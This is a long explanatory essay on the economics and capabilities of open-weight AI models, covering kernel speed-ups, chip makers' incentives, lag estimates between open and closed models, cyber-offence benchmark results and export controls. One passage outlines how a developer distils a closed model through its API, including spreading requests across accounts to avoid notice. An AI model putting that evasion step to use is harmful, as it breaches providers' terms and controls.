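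A small mismatch between a model and a chip's software can lose most of the chip's speed. AMD had a fast attention kernel that accepted 16 or 128 attention heads (parallel units of attention) per chip. Kimi K2.5 has 64 heads, so the kernel worked when the model was split across four chips, with 16 heads on each. Splitting it across eight chips left 8 heads on each, and vLLM switched to a slower kernel without warning. The fix was to repeat the 8 heads to make 16, which wastes some arithmetic but lets the fast kernel run. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* describes this as one of several changes that together raised the model's throughput on the MI355X by a factor of 7.7 in 25 days.

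### How much a tuned kernel gains

Kernels written for a particular machine can be much faster than general ones. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a training kernel for Nvidia's NVL72, a rack in which fast links connect 72 chips. Existing software for mixture-of-experts training was designed for small groups of chips with slower connections between them. On the NVL72, this software was slower than plain PyTorch with Nvidia's standard communication library in nearly half of the set-ups tested.

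One of their changes was to have each chip fetch the tokens for its experts instead of waiting for other chips to send them. Waiting required a signal from every sending chip, which took up 8–18% of the transfer time. Fetching removed almost all of this delay. On layers with the dimensions of four open models, including V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the new kernel processed up to 2.37 times as many tokens per second as the best public alternative. At Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, a real training run on 512 chips was 1.41 times as fast overall with the new kernel as with the company's previous software.

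The overall gain is smaller because the kernel speeds up only part of the work. If that part takes up a fraction p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Sul and colleagues cite earlier findings that the expert layers take more than half of training time. If those layers take 60% of the time and are made twice as fast, training as a whole should run 1.43 times as fast, which is close to what Cursor measured. With a speed-up of 1.41, 512 chips do as much work as 722 would without it. Renting the 210 extra chips at $3 per chip-hour would cost $630 an hour.

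The same formula explains why a large speedup for a single kernel often makes little difference to the whole model. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) reports that new kernels are 1.03 to 3.95 times as fast as the old ones, but that the whole model runs only 3% faster on AMD's MI350. A 3% gain would follow if the kernel with the largest speedup took up 4% of the running time. In *GC-MoE K3*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made K3's expert layer 1.13 times as fast on average as it is with SGLang's method. They timed a single layer on artificial inputs, so the gain for the whole model would be smaller.

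### Open models and rival chips

Anyone can adapt an open model to run on different chips, whereas a closed model runs only on the chips its developer chooses. A new chip maker can therefore offer customers a strong open model without the developer's permission. The cloud company DigitalOcean serves K3 on both Nvidia's B300 and AMD's MI350X. Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 on Huawei's chips, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Open models also make chips easier to compare, because an outside firm like SemiAnalysis can run the same weights on all of them and publish the results.

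Apple benefits as well, because Muse Spark Open gives individual users a reason to buy two of its expensive computers. The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and Meta optimised it for a pair of Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 8 bits per weight, it fits in their combined memory with room left for the cache. Each machine reads 1.2 terabytes per second. If the two take turns, each handling half of the layers, they could produce at most about 29 tokens per second without speculative decoding. That is slow for a busy office but fast enough for one person.

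But a model's design can also favour particular chips. K3 stores its experts in MXFP4, a format that uses 4 bits per weight plus a scale factor shared by every 32 weights. Nvidia's recent chips and AMD's MI355X have circuits that calculate directly with these numbers. AMD's older MI325X does not, and the software company Shakudo found that K3's normal kernels fail on it with an error. Engineers then have to convert the weights to another format, either beforehand, which takes up more memory, or during the calculation, which takes time. MXFP4 is an industry standard, but Nvidia also has its own 4-bit format, NVFP4. Baseten says it often converts new models to NVFP4 to make them faster on Nvidia's chips.

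The links between chips matter for the same reason. An NVL72 rack can keep the traffic between experts on its fast links, while eight-chip servers have to use a slower network much sooner. Shan and colleagues found that racks of Nvidia's GB300 beat every other system they tested on V4-Pro. Developers probably choose large numbers of experts because the design saves computation on any chip, not to help Nvidia, but it still gives an advantage to whoever sells the largest groups of closely connected chips.

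### Why a chip maker would pay for free models

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like printers and ink. If one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. Models and chips are complements because nobody can run a model without a chip.

Suppose a closed model costs $10 per million tokens, of which $2 pays for chips and $8 goes to the developer. Customers buy 100 million tokens. Then someone releases an equally good model for free, and hosting companies compete until the price falls to $3, which covers $2 for chips and $1 for the host. The effect depends on how much more people use the model at the lower price:

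| | Closed model | Free model, four times the use | Free model, same use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $3 | $3 |
| Tokens bought | 100 million | 400 million | 100 million |
| Spending on chips | $200 | $800 | $200 |
| Income of hosts | – | $400 | $100 |
| Income of the model's developer | $800 | – | – |

If use quadruples, spending on chips rises by $600. A chip maker with 80% of the market that keeps 70 cents of every dollar as profit would earn an extra $336, so making the free model would be profitable if it cost less than that. With 5% of the market, it would earn only $21 more. A dominant supplier therefore has much more reason than a small one to pay for something that helps all chip makers.

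A Letter a Day, a newsletter, applies this argument to Nvidia and says that every dollar a closed developer charges for its model is a dollar not spent on GPUs. But closed developers spend much of their income on chips. If the developer in the example would have used $500 of its $800 to train a new model, total spending on chips was already $700. The free model then adds only $100, and if use only triples, the chip maker takes in less than before. Nvidia therefore benefits from having plenty of free models, as long as they don't ruin the closed developers, which are among its biggest customers.

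### Nvidia

Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, according to a company filing cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. That is $5.2 billion a year, slightly more than Denain and Wu's estimate of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Nvidia can afford this, since its revenue was $130 billion in its 2025 financial year and has grown a great deal since.

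Nvidia's main family of open models is Nemotron. The third generation, which began in December 2025, ranges from 30 billion to 550 billion parameters. For parts of the family, Nvidia has also published training data, software and methods. In November 2026 it added a chemistry dataset and instructions for post-training scientific models on it. Publishing training materials also makes sense for a chip seller, because a customer who trains a model needs more chips than one who only runs it. On 1 December, Nvidia announced that the first Nemotron 4 model would follow in early 2027, with data and expertise from a coalition of partner companies.

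The money has not yet made Nemotron the best open model. In June, Shan and colleagues noted that the 550-billion-parameter version was still worse at coding than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. But Nvidia doesn't need the best model, since it also sells chips to the people who run K2.6.

Nvidia is much less open with CUDA. It publishes the source code of some libraries but not others, including cuBLAS, its standard library for multiplying tables of numbers. The licence has also long restricted attempts to translate CUDA programs to run on other companies' chips. This fits the complements argument, since a company gains by making the products used with its own cheaper, but loses if its own becomes easy to replace. AMD publishes most of ROCm, but this probably also reflects its market position, since it has a small share and needs outside programmers to improve its software.

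### Cloud companies and OpenAI

Cloud companies sell computing by the hour or by the token, so free models increase demand for their product too. They can get most of this benefit without paying to develop a model themselves. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said of open models in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away", as quoted in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay by the software analyst firm RedMonk. But Amazon does offer its customers other companies' open models, including Muse Spark Open.

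Google and Alibaba have invested more in their own models, partly to attract customers to their clouds. Both are selective about what they give away. Google releases small models called Gemma but keeps its strongest ones, Gemini, closed. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the permissive Apache licence, but attached commercial restrictions to the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. Small models bring in developers, while a large one given away without conditions would help rival clouds compete with Alibaba.

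OpenAI has less to gain from releasing weights, because it earns its money by selling access to its models. It withheld GPT-2 in 2019, released the weights nine months later, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in August 2025. It has never released the weights of a model while its business depended on that model. The gpt-oss models, the larger of which has about 120 billion parameters, were weaker than the models OpenAI was selling at the time, so it lost few customers by releasing them. The release also gave companies that insist on running models on their own machines an alternative to Chinese models.

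Serving engines attract investment for similar reasons. The team behind vLLM founded Inferact, and the team behind SGLang founded RadixArk. Shan and colleagues report that each company has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Both depend on a steady supply of open models that customers need help running.

### Meta's changes of policy

Meta's income comes from advertising. In 2024, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that releasing the Llama models did not undercut the company's revenue because Meta did not sell access to models. He also argued that good free models would keep Meta from depending on a competitor's closed model.

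Meta's releases nevertheless slowed. RedMonk counts 96 days between the announcement of Llama 3.1's largest version and the release of its weights, and Meta never released Behemoth, the largest model of the next generation. On 8 April 2026, it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. It reversed course again on 10 August, announcing Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters under the Apache licence (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). On the same day, Zuckerberg called for the US to lower barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones (Geo News, *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October.

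The new policy is less generous than the old one sounded. Muse Spark Open has its own licence, with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but not all, use the model for free. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument is also somewhat weaker now that Meta sells access to its models through an API, because a company that hosts Muse Spark Open can take those customers from Meta, which no company hosting Llama could do.

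### Chinese developers that sell access

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI sell access to the same models they give away. They can't rely on advertising or chip sales to cover the cost, so they need hosting revenue to cover much of it. Releasing a model attracts users, some of whom find the developer's own service the most convenient way to run it. Foreign companies that would never send their data to a server in China can also use the model, but they pay an American or European host. Moonshot's licence for K3 is an attempt to get a share of that money.

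Delaying the release of the weights also helps developers recover their costs. According to RedMonk, Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, compared with 100 days or more for many American developers. Moonshot was the only seller of K3 for its first eleven days, when interest was greatest, but two weeks is a short time to recover the cost of training. Investors and the Chinese state cover part of the shortfall. RedMonk mentions an $8 billion national fund for the AI industry, and doubts that startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have found a way to pay for open models in the long run.

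### Do free models discourage investment in new ones?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". As cloudmagazin (2026) explains the argument, open models spread existing abilities about as quickly as closed ones but slow the development of new abilities. If a free model soon matches every expensive one, investors have less reason to finance the next expensive one.

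The argument depends on how soon a comparable free model appears. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), writes that developers make their money in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and brings in $200 million a month after running costs. If an equally good free model appears after six months and removes all further profit, the developer has made a $200 million profit. If it appears after four months, the developer has lost $200 million, and investors may refuse to fund a successor.

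In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) replies to Ball that cheap substitutes do not usually stop investment. Linux is free and does much of what Windows does, and companies built Android and much of cloud computing on it while profits moved to other products. Stout argues that free models don't much threaten the developers of the best ones if customers still pay for the best, and that if customers won't pay, the improvement wasn't worth its price. Stout thinks Ball can't claim both that the best models are very valuable and that free ones will remove the incentive to build them.

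Both of Ball's claims can be true, however, if a model's value is large but brief. A model may be very valuable to customers for four months and still lose money because a free equivalent is released in the fifth. Linux is also an imperfect comparison. Thousands of programmers improve it a little at a time, and each version builds on the last, whereas a new base model usually requires one organisation to pay for a large training run. Stout's better point is that companies can finance models with profits from their other businesses, as Nvidia, Google and Meta do. But those companies may spend less on models than firms that depend on selling them, or spend the money on different things.

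Investors have not obviously lost interest. More than a year after DeepSeek's models first alarmed the stock market, RedMonk describes the money going into OpenAI and Anthropic as a bet on valuations of nearly $1 trillion. This doesn't refute Ball, since investment might have been even higher without open models, but the effect can't yet be large enough to stop the biggest developers from building. Ball's employer would benefit if governments accepted his argument, which is a reason to want better evidence for it.

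Some American officials and commentators also complain that Chinese companies give models away to ruin their competitors. Stout answers that this strategy is profitable only if the company can raise its prices later, which is hard when everyone already has the weights. That argument is right about any single model but weaker for a series of models. Moonshot can't charge for K2 now, but it has already imposed stricter terms on K3, and a developer whose rivals had given up could keep its next model closed.

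Companies that had built products on Llama learned in April 2026 that Meta's next flagship model would be closed. Their only options were to keep using the old weights or switch to another model. Switching was fairly easy because five other large developers had competitive open models by then, as AI Central points out. Those developers have different reasons for releasing models, so they are unlikely to all stop at once. But most of them either sell something that open models make more valuable or are spending investors' money while they look for something to sell.

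## How far open models trail closed ones, and why

Ball's argument about investment depends on how many months pass before a free model matches an expensive one. Estimates of this lag for the best open-weight models of 2026 range from about two to eight months. Much of that spread comes from which tests people use and how they count the months.

### Counting the months

To measure the lag, a researcher runs an open model on a set of tests and looks for the earliest closed model that scored at least as well:

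lag = release date of the open weights − date a closed model first reached that score

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, as Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. A lag measured on the day an open model is released is therefore shorter than the average over every day. The lag also depends on which release date is used. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind, based on the date its weights were released, but customers could use it through Moonshot's API eleven days earlier.

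The same method gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, which became the best American open-weight model on 1 December 2026. These figures show no steady trend.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how much better the leading model is. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro had 337 points and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. If a closed developer had released a model with 450 points the next day, the difference in points would have nearly quadrupled, but the lag would have grown by only a day.

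### Epoch AI's index

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To test significance, it randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. A closed model counted as significantly better if the open model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of the samples.

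This rule favours open models. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, which beats GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but not Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The scores are uncertain by several points, so K2.6 could still count as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag for the period since January 2023 at three months, so on this index it has grown slightly. Mozilla also estimated a lag of about four months for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

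### One model, several lags

Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that it matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, on Artificial Analysis's main index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Some of the scores behind CAISI's judgement, from its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), are below, in per cent.

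| Benchmark | What the model does | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
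| ExploitBench | Attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score close to the maximum on mathematics, so the differences between them appear mainly in long programming tasks. PortBench is probably the most informative test of these, because CAISI built it and keeps it private, so no developer can have trained on its questions. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

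To combine such results, CAISI uses a method from school testing that estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then rescales θ so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of tasks on which V4-Pro has an even chance.

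CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading closed models, and level with GPT-5. The benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI had fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. The estimates could differ without dishonesty, because developers work hardest on the benchmarks they track. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks.

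Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using the same set of benchmarks for all years, because each benchmark is useful only for models of a particular era. A test can't separate open models from closed ones if it is so easy that both score near 100% or so hard that both score near zero.

### Cyber tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its first test had 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those a data analyst might manage to those for specialists with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as two closed models that were four months older, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro,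 also open, did about as well as the closed model Opus 4.5, which was five months older than V4-Pro.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. However, V4-Pro did worse in the simulated attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The 4 to 7 month range therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than open models in general. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

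The comparison does not cover two large jumps that closed models made in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 was the first open model that AISI and CAISI jointly tested against these newer models. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first appeared four days before Moonshot released the weights. In the simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, the best American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and K3 in none.

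Other tests put the gap at about half a year. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve anything on CyScenarioBench. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and K3 now has too, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. On Epoch AI's cyber index in October, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached 6–7 months earlier, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The narrowing that AISI found may have been temporary, though the higher figure could also result from using a different index.

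K3's general scores were much closer to those of the leading models. At its launch, it had 57 points on Artificial Analysis's main index, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 for GLM-5.2. It also led all models on a test of automating work in business software, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that by August K3 had 60 points on the index, level with GLM-5.3 and behind Claude Opus 5, which led with 63. K3's score probably rose because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, which is why Raschka used a separate index built for comparing models over time.

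### Effort and hidden models

Testers also differ in how much effort they put into elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. CAISI used a prompt format that Zhipu recommends, and without it GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. That difference is enough to move the matching date by months on tests where the best models are a few points apart. AISI made no special effort to tune its set-up for open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. When V4-Pro refused a task, AISI only repeated the request.

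CAISI tested several closed models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities. The public can't use the models in that form, so the gap in hacking ability between open models and the closed models ordinary customers can use is smaller than the gap measured in these tests.

Unreleased models, by contrast, can make the measured lag too short. Every lag above starts from the day a closed model became public or reached the testers. If its developer had already been using it for two months, that developer's true lead is two months longer. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low partly because leading developers sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons.

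| Measurement | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3 | 3 months |
| yaroslavvb, general index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | Best each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, general tests | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, general tests | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 months |
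| AISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 in a long attack |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The shorter lags mostly come from public tests, and the longer ones from private tests or long tasks. A company choosing a model for routine work can probably rely on the shorter estimates. For unfamiliar or long work, six to eight months seems a safer guess. Models that fit on a home computer are further behind, but within about a year of the best closed models, according to an August 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

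### Ten times less computing

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A lag of a few months is surprisingly short given that gap in spending.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the estimated training computation. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the index, compared with GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that training K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, much more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. General progress in methods can explain only part of the difference in computation, since Moonshot itself claims a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency between K2 and K3, which came out a year apart.

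Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with few chips can compensate for the shortage. It can invent better methods, copy other developers' methods, or train on the outputs of their models.

A shortage of chips may push researchers towards efficient designs, as it seems to have done at DeepSeek. But testing new methods takes a lot of computation. American companies can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI therefore doubts that developers with few chips develop new methods faster.

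Copying methods works better. Within months of the release of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies had built their own, some with several times less computation. Copying keeps the lag short but doesn't remove it, because the copier still has to work out what was done and then train a model, which might take three months. Closed developers can also copy from open ones, and can do so more easily because open developers publish so much.

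The lag also depends on which companies choose to release weights, not just on their chips or what they can build. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, yet its best open model trails by nearly six months, while the best Chinese open models trail by less. If Anthropic or OpenAI published the weights of its best model, the lag would disappear.

### Export controls

Since 2022, the US has required licences for exports of the most powerful accelerators to China. But a Chinese company that could not legally buy such a chip could still rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. On 19 November 2026, a new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main parts:

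- Data centres need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, from which the department fears that chips are reaching China. Buyers with American headquarters are largely exempt.
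- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a design from an unapproved customer is not a restricted AI chip.

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the rule gives data centres until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. It therefore can't explain any lag measured so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud deals that companies have already delayed or cancelled because of the rule.

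The older controls let many restricted chips reach China. SemiAnalysis estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips. At 1.75 kilowatts per chip, the maximum for a B200 server, that would be about 850,000 chips, more than four times as many as xAI had in Memphis in 2025. The number would be smaller if the estimate includes cooling. Members of Congress are also asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into chips diverted through Singapore (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

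If 850,000 B200s worked together at the speed SK Telecom achieved, they could repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about six hours. No Chinese developer has nearly that many in one place, and many of the chips are older or busy serving customers. Still, the controls have clearly not prevented large training runs. They probably do more to limit experiments, reinforcement learning and service to customers, which take up most of a developer's chips.

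Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that China can't build more powerful models than the US without American chips, because it can make only a limited number of its own. He wants stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and opposes a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic competes with the companies the controls would hold back. But his argument is consistent with Epoch AI's view that chips matter most and that the lag is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years.

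Tang Jie, a leader of Zhipu AI, said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, and he has no obvious reason to exaggerate it. The gap could grow faster if the best closed models speed up their developers' research, because companies with more chips can run more copies of their models.

### Training on Huawei chips

Chinese developers could avoid the controls by training on Chinese chips. AI Central writes that Zhipu trained GLM-5, released in February 2026, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips "without a single NVIDIA GPU", but it gives no source, so the claim should be treated as unconfirmed. Chinese chip makers often announce that their chips support a new model, but this usually means inference, which is much easier than training.

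The claim could be true, because the large Ascend training runs that Liu and colleagues reported show that Huawei's chips can work together at the necessary scale. But those runs don't show that Zhipu used only Huawei's chips, or how much longer training took.

Even if the claim is true, GLM-5 was not the best open-weight model of its time. It scored 146.6 on Epoch AI's index in February, while Kimi K2.5 had scored 148.2 two weeks earlier and OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months before GLM-5. Training a model on Huawei chips alone would show that a Chinese developer can keep training models without Nvidia, but not that Huawei can make enough chips for several developers to keep up.

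### Distillation through an API

A developer can also learn from a closed model without seeing its weights. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as fixing bugs or using a web browser.
2. It sends them to the closed model through an API and saves the answers. To avoid attention, it may spread the requests over many accounts.
3. It removes bad answers, for example by running the code in them or comparing them with known solutions.
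4. It trains its own model to predict each saved answer token by token, just as in pre-training.
5. It often continues with reinforcement learning, which works better when the model can already solve some of the tasks.

This is cruder than the original form of distillation, in which the student model learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. An API usually returns only the text, and developers of closed models often hide most of the model's reasoning.

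If a developer collected 30 million exchanges averaging 2,000 tokens each, it would have 60 billion tokens, or 0.4% of a 15-trillion-token training set. At K3's price of $15 per million output tokens, the tokens would cost at most $900,000, and perhaps a few million dollars from a more expensive closed model.

The small percentage is misleading, though, because such data goes into post-training rather than pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 into another model takes only about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Lambert thinks that amount of data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

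### How much distillation explains

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. In July 2026, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Fable's outputs to improve K3, and said Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300s, which the export controls cover. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports these accusations but doesn't give the evidence for them or a reply from Moonshot.

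The Decoder suggests that K3's uneven results support the accusation. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so Claude's answers would contain little of it. A model trained on those answers would be strong in general knowledge and programming but weak at writing exploits, as K3 is. But K3's results would look the same if Moonshot had trained it little on hacking. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released soon afterwards, improved sharply at writing exploits after reinforcement learning on tasks that Zhipu set up itself. An open developer can therefore give its model a skill that is missing from closed models' answers.

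The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable. According to Raschka, Claude Fable 5 came out around 9 June 2026, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is enough to collect answers and fine-tune on them, but not to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Fable could therefore have contributed only to the last stage of K3's training, though Moonshot might have used older Claude models earlier.

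Amodei argues that distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow and brings them within a few months of the US. Epoch AI tried to quantify the gain but found only patchy evidence. On single benchmarks, distillation can sometimes cut the computation needed by a factor of a hundred or more. Across a broad range of tasks, Epoch guesses that the reduction is several-fold at most, which is not enough to make up for having a tenth of the computing power.

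Training on another model's answers also works less well in small models. R1 solved 80% of problems on the AIME mathematics test. Qwen models trained on its answers solved 73% with 32 billion parameters, 56% with 7 billion, and 29% with 1.5 billion. A model trained only on answers also doesn't practise recovering from its own mistakes. For long tasks, as Lambert points out, a developer usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning as well, which requires sandboxes and more chips.

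Distillation therefore probably shortens the lag by some months, but it isn't the main reason Chinese models are good. It also can't put a developer in the lead, because the teacher model has to exist first. Closed developers could make distillation harder by withholding their best models or selling access only to vetted customers, but ordinary customers would then lose access too.

### Do scarce chips lead to open release?

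A shortage of chips might explain why so many Chinese developers release weights. A developer that can't serve every customer loses little when another company serves the rest, and it gains users and a reputation. While Moonshot's subscriptions were paused, for example, it could not have signed up some of the people who went to other hosts.

The new export rule strengthens this motive. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train at home and run inference abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Moonshot may soon have to use a licensed data centre if it wants to rent large numbers of advanced chips in Malaysia. An American company can download K3 and serve its own customers without one, because it isn't providing computing to Moonshot.

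But several facts don't fit the explanation well. A company short of chips would normally raise its prices, and DeepSeek's are extremely low. In AISI's simulated attack, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. Moonshot also held back K3's weights when help from other hosts would have been most useful. Its licence terms for large hosts make sense if it wants income from hosting, but not if it mainly wants to shed excess customers.

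A chip shortage is also not necessary for a company to release weights, since Nvidia, Meta and Google all do so and have plenty of chips. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese search company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after R1's success and cited DeepSeek as a reason. This points to competition rather than a lack of hardware. The best evidence that shortages encourage openness is Alibaba, which has its own cloud and has kept some of its strongest models closed. But Alibaba would have reason to do that anyway, because it can earn more from closed models.

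The chip shortage probably gives Chinese developers less to lose by releasing their models openly, but it probably isn't the main reason they do so. If it were, a developer that obtained many more chips should start keeping its models closed. By the same reasoning, developers that lose access to chips they rent abroad should release more weights, sooner and on easier terms for foreign hosts. The months after February 2027 will partly test this second prediction.

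## What open release gives users, researchers and competitors

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer decides who may sell access to the model, at what price, for how long or in what form. Customers, rival companies and researchers all gain from this, but the evidence is much stronger for some gains than for others.

### Hosts that compete on price

Only the developer of a closed model and its partners can sell access to it. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, all at the same price, while sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3. If one of those sixteen charges much more than it spends on chips, electricity and staff, another can undercut it with the same weights, so prices should fall towards the cost of computing.

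Nagle and Yue collected daily prices and token counts from the marketplace OpenRouter between May and September 2025. The average price per million input tokens, weighted by use, was $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed models, so open models were 87% cheaper. Open models with more hosts tended to cost less, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation in prices. Competition probably doesn't explain the whole price difference between open and closed models, because some open models are small and would be cheap to run no matter who sold them.

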